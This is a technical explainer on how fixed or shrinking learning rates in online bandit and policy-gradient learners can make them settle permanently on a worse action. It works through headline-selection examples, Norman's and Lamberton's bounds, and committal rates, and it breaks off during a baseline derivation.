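# Can a fixed learning rate lock an online-updated AI system into the wrong behaviour?

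## What a fixed learning rate does over time

A learning rate is a number that sets how much a machine-learning system changes its parameters, or internal settings, in response to each new piece of data. Many systems stop learning before anyone uses them. Others keep changing their parameters based on data they receive while in use, which is called online updating. For example, a news site's software may adjust its choice of headlines after every click, and a shop's pricing program its prices after every sale.

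The designer of an online-updated system must decide whether the learning rate should shrink as the system gains experience or stay fixed. Under a fixed learning rate, usually written η, the millionth observation gets the same weight as the first. A system that keeps responding in this way can still get stuck under some learning rules, but not under others. Much of the difference comes from the random part of the updates, which persists in every state under some rules but dies out in certain states under others.

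### One update rule and two headlines

Nearly all the rules in question share one form:

new parameters = old parameters + η × (noisy signal)

The signal is whatever the rule computes from the latest observation, such as an error or a reward. It is noisy because a single observation is a poor guide to the average. Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, write the signal as a sum of two parts. With a fixed rate their formula becomes

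θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + η · [h(θₙ) + Mₙ₊₁]

where θₙ stands for the parameters after n updates, h(θₙ) for the average signal at that point, and Mₙ₊₁ for the noise, whose average is zero. The product η · h(θₙ) is the drift: the average direction and size of the next update, given the system's present state. Mathematicians call procedures of this kind stochastic approximation.

Suppose the news site has two headlines for one story, and 60% of readers click on headline A when they see it, while 50% click on headline B. The software starts without these figures, and each visit provides data only on the headline shown. This is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among actions with unknown average rewards, where the learner observes only the reward of the action it chose. The gap between the best action and the next best, Δ, is 0.1 clicks per reader. If the site shows B to all of its first 1,000 readers, it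 loses 100 clicks on average. This loss is the regret, the total reward lost up to a given time by not always taking the best action. The 1,000 readers are the horizon T, the number of steps over which the system is judged. To discover that A is better, the software must sometimes show the headline that currently looks worse, which is called exploration.

In *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) studied a very simple rule that can do this job. They studied it as a way to divide a fund between two traders. Let x be the probability that the software shows A. When the reader clicks, x moves a fraction η of the way toward 1 if the software showed A, or toward 0 if it showed B. Without a click, x stays the same.

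When x = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the next reader raises x by 0.05 with probability 0.3, lowers it by 0.05 with probability 0.25, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the drift is 0.0025. In general, the drift is ηΔx(1 − x). This is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so on average the rule moves toward the better headline. But the standard deviation of a single update in the example is about 0.037, roughly fifteen times the drift.

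### Why anyone would keep the rate fixed

The classical theory recommends a rate that shrinks. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who wants the level of some input, a dose for instance, at which the average response hits a target, and who gets only one noisy response per trial. Their method raises the level after a response below the target and lowers it after a response above, in proportion to the miss, with multipliers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. For bounded responses whose average rises with the level, they proved that the method converges to the right level if

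Σ aₙ = ∞ and Σ aₙ² < ∞.

The first condition is that the multipliers add up without limit, so that the procedure can move as far as it needs to from a bad starting point. The second is that their squares have a finite sum, so that the total noise stays finite and later steps can no longer move the estimate far from where it has settled. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets both conditions. A fixed rate η meets the first but not the second, because η² + η² + η² + … grows without limit.

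These conditions are sufficient, but the second is stricter than necessary. Lauand, Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2023), in *The case for and against fixed step-size*, cite later work showing that, under mild assumptions, convergence holds for multipliers n^(−ρ) with any ρ above 0 and up to 1, even though the squares have a finite sum only when ρ exceeds 1/2. The rate still has to shrink, and they write that there is "little hope for convergence" with a fixed one.

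Designers still fix the learning rate because it lets the system adapt when conditions change. In the simplest learning rule, m is a running estimate of how often readers click on headline A. After each showing, m is replaced by m + η(y − m), where y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. An observation k steps old then has weight η(1 − η)^k. With η = 0.1, the newest observation counts for 10% of the estimate, the one before it for 9%, and the one ten steps back for about 3.5%, while the latest seven together count for just over half. Because older observations count for less, the estimate shifts when readers' tastes do. If η is replaced by 1/n, where n is the number of showings so far, the estimate is the plain average of all observations, and after 10,000 readers the next one can move it by less than a ten-thousandth.

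A second reason to use a fixed rate is speed. In *Weak Convergence Properties of Constrained Emphatic Temporal-difference Learning*, Yu (2016) discusses a method for predicting future rewards. An earlier proof that the method converges required the rate to fall like 1/t, which Yu remarks is too narrow a range for applications, because progress becomes too slow when the steps become too small, and the environment may be changing anyway. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, likewise explain that fixed rates are preferred because they can reach useful solutions sooner within a given computing budget. There is also a case for fixed rates when the environment does not change. Sutton, Koop and Silver, in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, give a small example of an unchanging problem on which a learner that keeps tracking can do better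 than any learner that converges, and they found the same on a larger problem in computer Go.

### Hovering: the noise persists

If each showing of headline A independently gets a click with probability 0.6, the running estimate m with η = 0.1 never settles, however long it runs. Even when m is exactly 0.60, the next outcome moves it to 0.64 or 0.54. The drift, η(0.6 − m), pulls it back towards 0.60 on average, but each new outcome moves it again.

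How wide is the resulting scatter? Each update multiplies the existing error by 1 − η and adds η times a fresh piece of noise. If v is the variance of the error and σ² the variance of one flip, the variance after the update is (1 − η)²v + η²σ². In the long run the variance before and after must be equal, and solving for it gives

v = ησ² / (2 − η),

which is the long-run term in the worked example that Borkar and Meyn give. For a 60% coin σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so v is about 0.0126 and the standard deviation about 0.11. This is the precision of a plain average over nineteen flips, however many million the estimate has in fact seen. Cutting η to 0.01 brings the standard deviation down to about 0.035, but the influence of a bad starting value then takes 69 steps to halve instead of about seven. Borkar and Meyn draw the natural conclusion that the rate should be neither too small nor too large.

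The standard deviation of 0.11 is slightly larger than the gap of 0.1 between the two headlines. If the site kept such an estimate for each headline, and could somehow observe a response to both at every step, it would rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. It would keep losing clicks this way for as long as it ran, but it would not get stuck on the wrong order, because later updates would keep reversing the errors.

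Wang and colleagues prove a general version. From any starting point, the distribution of the parameters converges geometrically fast to a single long-run distribution, so the effect of early chance events fades. The scatter of that long-run distribution around the target is of order √η. Two of their assumptions are especially important. The average update must bring any two starting points closer together, and the noise must include a component that has positive variance in every direction, whatever the parameter values.

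The system may hover around a point slightly off the target. *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* treats such an offset as the general case under a fixed rate, and the coin is an exception because its pull is exactly proportional to the distance. If the pull were stronger on one side of the target than on the other, the average position would be slightly off the target, because the average drift has to be zero in the long run. According to *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024), the offset is of order η.

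Averaging the parameters over time removes the scatter but not the offset. Lauand and colleagues therefore argue that a fixed rate may be preferable for optimisation, even where there are several local minima, but they prefer a shrinking rate for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). The offset is of order η, so the designer can reduce it by choosing a smaller fixed rate, though learning will then be slower.

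### Stopping: the noise dies out

The headline rule, by contrast, has two absorbing states, x = 1 and x = 0, which it never leaves once it is there. At x = 1 the software always shows A, and a click moves x a tenth of the way towards 1, where it already is. At x = 0 the software always shows B, and x can't change either.

The problem starts before x gets that far. At x = 0.01, only one reader in a hundred sees headline A. The drift has fallen from 0.0025 to 0.0001, and the standard deviation of an update from 0.037 to less than 0.008. The rule explores only through x itself, so evidence in favour of A becomes scarce when the software most needs it. Neither of Wang and colleagues' assumptions holds, because the noise vanishes at both ends and, near x = 0, the average update pushes neighbouring starting points apart.

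If x starts between 0 and 1, it never reaches either, because each update covers only a fraction of the remaining distance. But it can converge to one of them, and if it converges fast enough, the software may never show the other headline again. Lamberton and colleagues call x = 0, where the software shows only the worse headline, a "noiseless trap". They proved that for every fixed η the rule has a positive probability of converging to it.

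The point x = 0 is unstable, in the sense that the drift carries any slightly larger x further away. Pemantle showed in 1990 that a process with shrinking steps has no chance of converging to such a point, and *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2010) extends this theorem to other unstable sets. Neither theorem contradicts the result above, because both assume, roughly, that there is enough noise at the unstable point to push the process away, and at x = 0 there is none.

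A learner can also fluctuate around a healthy level for a very long time and then stop permanently, just as an animal population can seem stable for generations and still die out. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with Constant Step Size* (Marmet, 2013) applies this idea to fixed-rate processes with an absorbing set, which is a set of states the process cannot leave. It studies the distribution of the process given that absorption has not yet happened. Under Marmet's assumptions, as the step size goes to zero, this distribution settles on the interior, away from the absorbing set. A long record of healthy fluctuation is therefore weak evidence that a system has no state in which it could stop.

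### The differential equation that follows the drift

Most of the theory of such rules rests on a device that Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with Constant Step Size Whose Average Is Cooperative*, credit to Ljung in 1977. If η is small, the parameters need many updates to move any appreciable distance, and over that many updates the noise largely cancels. The path should then lie close to a smooth curve whose velocity is the average signal:

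dx/dt = h(x), with t = η × (number of updates).

For the headline rule the equation is dx/dt = Δx(1 − x), and its solution is

x(t) = x₀ / (x₀ + (1 − x₀)e^(−Δt)).

If the software starts at x₀ = 0.01, almost committed to the worse headline, the curve reaches 0.5 at t ≈ 46, or about 460 readers at η = 0.1, and 0.99 after about another 460. It climbs to 1 from any start above zero. The worse headline can still win, even though the equation alone implies that it never does.

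Part of the explanation is the order of two limits. The theorem behind the device, in the form Benaïm and Hirsch use, first fixes a stretch of t and then lets η go to zero. The probability that the process strays from the curve by more than a given distance, however small, at some point in that stretch then also goes to zero. Lock-in concerns the opposite order, where η is fixed first and time runs on without end. A departure from the curve that is unlikely in any one stretch then has many chances to occur, and a single departure that ends in an absorbing state is enough for lock-in.

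The equation also leaves out the noise and contains only the average signal, so two rules with the same drift share the same equation even if one of them hovers and the other stops. Lamberton and colleagues write that "stability is a second-order property", while the differential equation is a first-order approximation. Benaïm and Hirsch show that, for small fixed rates and a certain class of drifts, the process in the long run spends nearly all of its time close to stable points of the equation. But they also assume that the noise does not degenerate, meaning that it always leaves the process some chance of departing from the curve. The headline rule breaks that assumption at x = 0.

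*Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) reports the same pattern in simulations of paired players who adjust their probability of cooperating after each round of a game. With small learning rates, the equation was a good guide to the early and middle parts of a run, but it could be misleading about the final state.

### Permanent and lasting lock-in

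Izquierdo and colleagues wanted to explain in what sense players "lock" into mutual cooperation. In earlier experiments with the same model, Macy and Flache had counted the runs that locked, and in some experiments every run did. Yet under the model, every outcome of the game still had a positive probability after any finite number of rounds.

Permanent lock-in is convergence to a worse behaviour that is never undone. Because this is a claim about infinite time, no simulation can establish it, however long; it requires a proof about the learning rule. Lasting lock-in is a worse behaviour that would eventually be undone, but only after the horizon T, the end of the period that matters. Whether it has occurred depends on T as much as on the learning rule, so a proof that the system eventually finds the best action does not rule it out.

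The headlines can illustrate the second kind too. Lower η from 0.1 to 0.001, and suppose that x has fallen to 0.01. If the process follows its differential equation closely, x will climb back to even odds, but only after about 46,000 readers. A story that stays on the front page for 10,000 readers will be gone long before then, with nearly 1,000 clicks lost. Under this rule, a smaller η makes permanent lock-in less likely, as Lamberton and colleagues also proved, but it lengthens the recovery from any bad position the software gets into.

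## Learning rules that can settle on the worse action for good

Engineers call the rule that chose the headlines linear reward-inaction, because it responds to successes and ignores failures. It works the same way with more than two actions. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning* explains, it always settles on a single action, though that action is not always the best one.

Psychologists had the rule first and used it to describe animals choosing between two arms of a maze, assuming that a rat learns only when it finds food. Lamberton and colleagues credit the rule to Norman, but Norman's *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers* (1968) refers to a 1955 book by Bush and Mosteller. Shapiro and Narendra arrived at the rule independently in 1969, as a way for a machine to improve its own settings.

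An earlier paper that Narendra co-wrote reported that the rule was optimal, meaning that it was certain to end on the best action in any unchanging environment. *Learning Automata* (Narendra and Thathachar, 1974) corrected this. The average of x, the probability of the better action, rises at every step and cannot exceed 1, but it can level off below 1. The faulty argument assumed that the average must tend to 1, and x with it. If 98% of runs end at x = 1 and 2% end at x = 0, the average rises only to 0.98. A small enough η still brings the average as close to 1 as the designer likes, a property that engineers call ε-optimality.

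### A rising average and a falling run

Suppose 60% of readers click on headline A and 40% on headline B, so the gap Δ is 0.2, and let η = 0.1. Suppose also that x has fallen to 0.01 at one site. With probability 0.006, the next reader sees A and clicks, and x rises to 0.109. With probability 0.396, the reader sees B and clicks, and x falls to 0.009. The average change is about +0.0002, which favours A, but x is 66 times as likely to fall as to rise. Near zero, x drifts upward on average only because of rare large jumps, and each click on B makes the next jump less likely.

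The noise shrinks along with the drift. *How fast is the bandit?* (Lamberton and Pagès, 2005) shows that the variance of a single update lies between η²p_B·x(1 − x) and η²p_A·x(1 − x), where p_A and p_B are the success rates of the two actions. The variance is therefore zero at x = 0 and x = 1 for any η. It has to be zero at x = 0 because x is a probability, and random changes that averaged zero would sometimes make it negative.

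A learning rule whose noise fades can still reach the best action. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that softmax policy gradient, which adjusts scores for the actions and turns them into probabilities, does so at any constant learning rate. Fading noise is therefore not enough to prove that linear reward-inaction can fail, and a proof has to show a way in which it does.

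### An unbroken run of the worse choice

Lamberton and colleagues found a very simple one. If the software happens to show B to every reader from the start, nothing can raise x. After K clicks, x has fallen from its starting value x₀ to x₀(1 − η)^K. This is also the chance that the next reader sees A and ends the run, so that chance shrinks geometrically with the number of clicks.

The run has infinitely many occasions to break, so one might expect it to break eventually. Whether it must depends on how fast the chances shrink. A reader clicks on B with probability p_B, so the n-th reader's chance of seeing A is on average x(1 − p_Bη)^(n−1). Added up over all readers, this comes to x/(p_Bη), or 12.5 in the example. The total is finite, and for that reason the product of all the chances of *not* breaking the run,

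P(B for ever) = E ∏ₙ (1 − x(1 − η)^(Kₙ)),

stays above zero. Here Kₙ is the number of clicks before the n-th reader, and E denotes the average over the possible sequences of clicks.

To get an explicit number, Lamberton and colleagues take the logarithm of the product. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the product is at least the exponential of the average logarithm. They expand each logarithm as a power series, sum over readers first, and use the fact that 1 − (1 − η)^m is never smaller than η for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result is

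P(ends on B) ≥ (1 − x)^(1/(p_Bη)).

In the example, the exponent is 25, so the bound is the probability that 25 readers in a row see B while x stays at its starting value. If x starts at 0.5, this probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

That probability is tiny, but the argument also applies from any later point. From x = 0.01, the same formula gives 0.99²⁵, or 0.78. A site that has drifted that far towards the worse headline will more often than not stay with it for ever, although under the differential equation it always returns to A.

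### How likely failure is

In the other direction, Lamberton and colleagues proved that

P(ends on B) ≤ [2p_Aη / (Δ(1 − η)²)] · (1/x − 1).

The upper bound goes to zero with η, but it is a poor guide to the actual risk. With x = 0.5 and η = 0.1 it is 0.74, about 25 million times the lower bound. The lower bound is so small because it counts only runs in which no reader ever sees A, whereas readers can see A many times in a run that still ends on B. At this η, the upper bound is also weaker than the one implied by the drift alone. Because x ends at either 0 or 1, its final average equals the probability of ending on A, and that average only rises from its starting value of 0.5. The probability of failure is therefore below 0.5 at any η, and for these two headlines the theorem improves on this only when η is below about 0.07. Lamberton and colleagues say they do not know whether their bounds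 are the best possible.

Much better ones were already in print. Norman set out in 1968 to give the first proof that failure is rare when η is small. His method was to look for a function of the current probabilities that equals 1 when the rule is locked on the worse action and 0 when it is locked on the better one, and whose average never rises from one step to the next. The starting value of such a function can be no lower than its average at the end of the run, which is the probability of failure. A function whose average never falls gives a lower bound in the same way. Norman found that exponentials serve both purposes. Let q = 1 − x be the starting probability of the worse action, and let

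F(a) = (e^(aq/η) − 1) / (e^(a/η) − 1).

The probability of failure is at most F(a), where a solves (eᵃ − 1)/a = p_A/p_B, and at least F(a), where a solves (1 − e⁻ᵃ)/a = p_B/p_A. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the solutions are about 0.763 and 0.874. With η = 0.1 and even starting odds, the probability of failure is between 1.2% and 2.2%.

A simpler formula gives a single figure, at the price of being an approximation. For small η, one can treat x as a point in continuous random motion, with drift ηΔx(1 − x) and variance η²p̄x(1 − x) per step, where p̄ is the mean of the two success rates. The probability u(x) of ending on B then satisfies

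ηΔx(1 − x)·u′ + ½η²p̄x(1 − x)·u″ = 0, with u(0) = 1 and u(1) = 0.

The factor x(1 − x) cancels, because drift and noise fade together, and the solution is

u(x) = (e^(−cx) − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)), with c = 2Δ/(ηp̄).

Mosteller and Tatsuoka proposed this kind of estimate in 1960. In *Slow Learning with Small Drift in Two-Absorbing-Barrier Models*, Norman (1971) justified it as a limit in which η goes to zero and the gap shrinks in proportion. In the example, the gap is twice η and neither is especially small, but the estimate still falls inside the 1968 bounds at every learning rate in the table. The table's entries are all probabilities of ending on B from x = 0.5, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4.

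| η | Lamberton and colleagues: at least | Lamberton and colleagues: at most | Norman's 1968 bounds | Diffusion estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.003 | no information (above 1) | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.74 | 0.012 to 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.33 | 0.00016 to 0.00049 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01 | 6 × 10⁻⁷⁶ | 0.06 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Narendra and Thathachar describe the choice of parameters in such rules as the classical problem of speed versus accuracy. In the table, halving η from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly doubles the time the rule needs but cuts the risk of failure about fiftyfold. At η = 0.01, permanent lock-in is mathematically possible but negligibly likely when the rule starts from even odds.

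The risk is this low only if the two actions are clearly different and the rule starts without favouring either. Norman proved that the probability of failure depends on the success rates only through their ratio. Headlines that attract 6% and 4% of readers therefore carry the same risk as headlines that attract 60% and 40%, although the rule takes ten times as long to settle with the lower rates. The risk grows as the ratio approaches 1. If B attracts 50% of readers instead of the 40% in the earlier example, Norman's bounds at η = 0.1 rise to 13% and 15%, which means about one site in seven would settle on the worse headline.

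The starting point matters even more. From x = 0.01, with the original 60% and 40%, the probability of failure is bounded between 92% and 93% for η = 0.1. Even for η = 0.01 it is between 42% and 47%, so the last row of the table gives little reassurance about a system that starts nearly committed to the worse action.

Norman pointed out that because the probability of failure is a convex function of the starting point, a group of learners with mixed starting points fails more often than a group whose members all start at the average. By the diffusion estimate, if half the sites start at x = 0.3 and half at x = 0.7, about 4.7% of them end on the worse headline at η = 0.1, compared with 1.8% when all start at 0.5. He suggested that this might explain a small discrepancy in a maze experiment by Weinstock and colleagues, where a few more of the real rats than of the simulated ones ended up on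 the less rewarding side. The simulated rats had all started with even odds, but there was no reason to believe that all the real rats had.

How permanent is the lock-in? One could imagine a site that tends towards B but still shows A to an occasional reader for ever. Norman ruled this out for the fixed rate by computing the average number of times the rule switches from one action to the other over an infinite run:

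[(2 − η(p_A + p_B)) / (ηΔ)] · [(1 − x) − P(ends on B)].

For the two headlines at η = 0.1, this is about 46. Each run eventually stops switching headlines and shows every later reader the same one, so a failed run soon stops producing data about the better headline.

The loss then grows without limit. Gadat, Panloup and Saadane (2015) point out in *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms* that if a rule can fail, its regret grows in proportion to the horizon, at a rate of at least roughly Δ times the probability of failure. In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.018, or 3.6 lost clicks per thousand readers, averaged over successful and failed runs. Good bandit algorithms keep regret to the order of the square root of the horizon. A variant that also slightly lowers the chosen action's probability each time that action goes unrewarded can also achieve this, if its step sizes shrink suitably.

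Linear reward-inaction also lacks the ability to follow a changing environment, which is what designers usually want from a fixed learning rate. Narendra and Thathachar report that when success rates vary slowly, rules of this type tend to lock on to one action and lose their ability to change. A rule that has correctly settled on A is therefore stuck with the worse action if readers' tastes later reverse.

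### Shrinking the rate is not enough

Shrinking the learning rate over time does not always stop this rule from settling permanently on the worse action, even if the rates meet Robbins and Monro's conditions. Those conditions require the rates to have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one. Suppose the rate for the n-th reader is C/(n + C), where C is a positive constant. This meets both conditions for every C, but Lamberton and colleagues proved that the rule is certain to end on the better action only if C ≤ 1/p_B. If p_B = 0.4, the limit is 2.5, so a rule with C = 5 can lock in permanently. If the rate shrinks more slowly, like (C/(n + C))^α with α below 1, the rule can settle on the worse action for any C.

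The threshold depends on how fast x, the chance of showing A, falls during an unbroken run of B. Each reader in the run multiplies x, on average, by 1 − p_B × (current rate), so with rates C/(n + C), x falls like n^(−C·p_B). The sum of these values over all n is finite if C·p_B exceeds 1 and infinite otherwise. If the sum is finite, the run may last for ever, just as under a fixed rate. If it is infinite, the chances of showing A to later readers still have an infinite sum however long the run has lasted, so some reader is sure to break it. If the rate shrinks more slowly than C/(n + C), clicks on B drive x down faster and the sum is again finite.

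The 2004 paper proved some rates safe and others unsafe, but left a narrow gap between them, which it listed as its main open question. Lamberton and Pagès largely closed the gap a year later. They showed that, for rates that never increase and whose squares have a finite sum, failure is possible exactly when the average x at each step of an unbroken run of B has a finite sum over all steps.

Even if every run of B ends, x might still tend to zero, so checking that runs end isn't enough to show that a rate is safe. A comparison with Pólya's urn, an old model in probability, helps here. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of red and black balls and puts it back with another of the same colour. Each draw moves the proportion of black balls towards 1 or 0, covering a fraction of the remaining distance equal to one over the new number of balls. This is linear reward-inaction with every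 choice a success and a rate that shrinks like 1/n. The proportion settles at a random value strictly between 0 and 1, and if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value is equally likely. A fixed rate of 0.1 corresponds to an urn in which each draw converts a tenth of the contents to the colour drawn, and the contents of that urn always tend to a single colour.

Lamberton and colleagues proved that, for suitably shrinking rates, x behaves as in Pólya's urn when the two actions are equally good, so it never tends to zero. They then compared this case with one where A has a higher success rate, using the same random numbers for both. At every step x is at least as high when A is better, so it cannot tend to zero in that case either. Since 0 and 1 are the only possible limits when the success rates differ, x must tend to 1.

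These proofs assume that each reader's response is independent of the others, which is seldom realistic. In *On ergodic two-armed bandits*, Tarrès and Vandekerkhove (2014) weakened this assumption considerably. They allow any sequence of successes and failures, provided that each action's average success rate converges to a long-run value at a certain minimum speed, which can be very slow. The same shrinking learning rates still lead to the better action, as long as they never increase. They also note that the first criteria for guaranteed convergence came thirty years after the rule itself.

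A designer does not know p_B in advance, but C = 1 is safe for any p_B, since no success rate exceeds 1. However, Lamberton and Pagès show that with this rate, 1/(n + 1), the probability of choosing the worse action falls only like n^(−Δ). For a gap Δ of 0.2, reducing that probability by a factor of ten takes 100,000 times as many readers. A larger C makes the rule faster, until C is large enough that the rule can settle on the worse action for good, so they call the two-armed bandit a very "moral" procedure. They add that the two traders in their own application usually perform about equally well, which makes the safe rate too slow to be of much use.

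Over 10,000 readers, the safe rule, with rate 1/(n + 1), loses more clicks on average than the rule with η fixed at 0.1, if both start at x = 0.5 and the success rates are 0.6 and 0.4. If x followed the drift exactly under the safe rule, the site would still be showing B to about 15% of readers at the end and would have lost about 350 clicks. Random scatter can only increase the average loss, because it reduces the average drift. For the fixed rule, the diffusion estimate gives an average loss of about 45 clicks, of which 36 come from the 1.8% of runs that lock in. The fixed rule's loss grows in proportion to the number of readers and must eventually exceed the safe rule's, but with these numbers that takes more than a billion readers.

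## Policy gradient: which versions always find the best action

Linear reward-inaction changes the probability x directly. Policy gradient methods instead keep a score for each action, turn the scores into probabilities, and adjust the scores in the direction that should raise the average reward. Engineers use these methods far more widely, including to train language models. Some versions can settle permanently on a worse action, as linear reward-inaction can. The simplest version always finds the best action eventually, at any fixed learning rate, if each action has its own score and the rewards meet a few conditions.

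### Two ways to follow the gradient

Let θₐ be the score of action a. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^(θₐ) / Σ_b e^(θ_b)

If r(b) is the mean reward of action b, the average reward is J = Σ_b π(b)r(b). A small increase in θₐ raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on J gives the gradient:

∂J/∂θₐ = π(a) · (r(a) − J)

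The learner doesn't know the mean rewards, so it has to estimate this from the one action it took and the reward R that followed. Softmax policy gradient does so with the update

θₐ ← θₐ + η(1 − π(a))R for the chosen action a,
θ_b ← θ_b − ηπ(b)R for every other action b.

Averaged over the possible choices and rewards, these changes equal η times the gradient.

The factor 1 − π(a) makes the updates smaller when the chosen action's probability is close to 1. In the example of the two headlines, where A gets clicks from 60% of readers and B from 40%, let x be the probability of showing A. If x has fallen to 0.01 and η = 0.1, a click on B raises B's score by only 0.001 and lowers A's by the same amount, so x falls to 0.00998. Linear reward-inaction would have cut it to 0.009. Each further click on B lowers x by about 2ηx², so 1/x rises by about 2η per click, and x falls only like 1/(2ηK) over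 K clicks.

Natural policy gradient removes this factor. It rescales the gradient so that the size of a step reflects how much the probabilities change, and not how much the scores do. With softmax probabilities the resulting update is very short:

θₐ ← θₐ + ηR/π(a) for the chosen action a, with no change to the other scores.

Dividing by π(a) makes up for how rarely the learner takes some actions, so on average each action's score rises by η times its mean reward. But even when π(a) is close to 1, each further reward still adds about η to the score. Starting from even odds, K clicks in a row on B reduce x to about 0.5·e^(−ηK).

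If the learner knew the exact gradient, the natural version would be the better choice. For small η it follows dx/dt = Δx(1 − x), as linear reward-inaction does, and approaches the best action exponentially fast. The plain version follows dx/dt = 2Δx²(1 − x)², and its distance from the best action shrinks only as 1/t. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that the same contrast holds for any number of actions, but that the ranking reverses when the learner has to estimate the gradient from samples. Natural policy gradient then has a positive probability of converging to any action, including the worst.

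### When a learner stops trying an action

The sum that decided whether a run of B could last for ever under linear reward-inaction applies to any learner and any action. If an action's probabilities over all steps have a finite sum, the learner tries it only finitely many times, and if the sum is infinite, the learner tries it infinitely many times. This is the Borel–Cantelli lemma, and an extended version covers learners whose probabilities depend on what has happened so far.

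Suppose that the probability of trying an action at step t is 0.5·e^(−t/2), for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The values start at 0.5, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.11, and the whole series adds up to 1.27, so on average the learner tries the action 1.27 times in all of history. The chance that it never does so is

(1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.303)(1 − 0.184)(1 − 0.112) ··· ≈ 0.21.

After the first ten steps, whatever happened in them, there is a 99% chance that the learner never tries the action again.

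Now let the probabilities be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They also tend to zero, but their sum grows without limit. The chance that the learner has still not tried the action by the time its probability reaches 1/n is

1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 ··· (n − 1)/n = 1/n,

which goes to zero. The same cancellation works from any later starting point, so there is no last time.

The two gradient rules give different results on this test. The table shows x after K clicks in a row on headline B, starting from even odds.

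| Rule | x after K clicks on B | K = 1,000, η = 0.1 | Sum over an endless run of B | Can the run last for ever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward-inaction | 0.5(1 − η)^K | 9 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | finite | yes |
| Natural policy gradient | about 0.5·e^(−ηK) | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | finite | yes |
| Softmax policy gradient | about 1/(2ηK) for large K | 0.005 | infinite | no |

After a thousand clicks on B, softmax policy gradient with η = 0.1 still shows A to about one reader in two hundred. The probability of showing A after K clicks on B is about 1/(2ηK), and the sum of these probabilities over K is infinite for any fixed η.

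### The early failures

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem using natural policy gradient on a very simple bandit with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. The learner subtracts a baseline, a number b, from each reward before it updates. Baselines are standard because a well-chosen one makes the updates less noisy and none of them changes the average update.

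A baseline can still change which arm the learner settles on. If b = −1, the worse arm's reward of 0 counts as 0 − (−1) = 1, so every pull of that arm makes the next pull more likely. Chung and colleagues proved that for any fixed η and any fixed baseline below zero, the learner has a positive probability of pulling the worse arm forever. With b = −1, η = 0.5 and even starting odds, the chance that it never pulls the better arm is about 24%. They also simulated three learning rates, with 100 runs of 200 steps at each. From the lowest rate to the highest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs converged to the worse arm.

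Chung and colleagues showed that variance cannot fully explain why some versions fail to find the best action. The variance of the natural gradient estimate can grow without limit as an action's probability approaches zero, whereas standard convergence proofs assume that it stays bounded. To separate the baseline's effect from that of variance, they compared baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance one, which give updates with exactly the same variance. On a three-armed bandit with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0, and a start that strongly favoured the worst arm, some of the fifteen runs with the lower baseline ended on the second-best arm, while all the runs with the higher baseline reached the best.

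The minimum-variance baseline also failed in some runs. It can lie below 0.7, and then each pull of the second arm raises that arm's probability. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 has larger variance but leads to the best arm with probability 1, because the update then favours the best arm whichever arm the learner pulls. However, a designer would already have to know the two highest rewards to place the baseline there.

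In 2021 Mei and colleagues turned this into a general measure, the committal rate. Suppose the learner happens to choose action a at every step. The committal rate is the largest power α for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α (strictly, the least upper bound of such powers). It is 1 for softmax policy gradient and infinite for natural policy gradient without a baseline. They proved that a learner is certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse action.

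The safety threshold for linear reward-inaction with learning rates C/(n + C) is C·p_B ≤ 1. This is the same condition in another form, because C·p_B is in effect that rule's committal rate.

A low committal rate does not guarantee that a rule finds the best action. A rule that never changes its scores has a committal rate of zero and learns nothing. Natural policy gradient with a baseline above the best reward lowers the probability of the action it just took, so it keeps switching between actions and never settles on one.

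Mei and colleagues proved that a learner which commits equally fast to the best action and to some worse one cannot both be certain to find the best action and converge faster than 1/t. The theorem also requires that choosing the best action every time leaves that action's probability at least as high as any other sequence of choices would. The researchers note that many successful algorithms build on natural policy gradient, and they think this explains why practitioners often have to run such an algorithm with several random seeds before it works. Their theorems cover only rewards without noise, so this explanation is plausible but not proved for the settings practitioners work in.

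### Repairing natural policy gradient with a baseline

A designer can bring the committal rate down to 1 without knowing which action is best. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, studied natural policy gradient with J, the learner's own current average reward, as the baseline. The chosen action's score then changes by η(R − J)/π(a). If π(a) is close to 1, J is close to r(a), and for rewards between 0 and 1

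r(a) − J = Σ_b π(b)(r(a) − r(b)) ≤ 1 − π(a), where b runs over the other actions.

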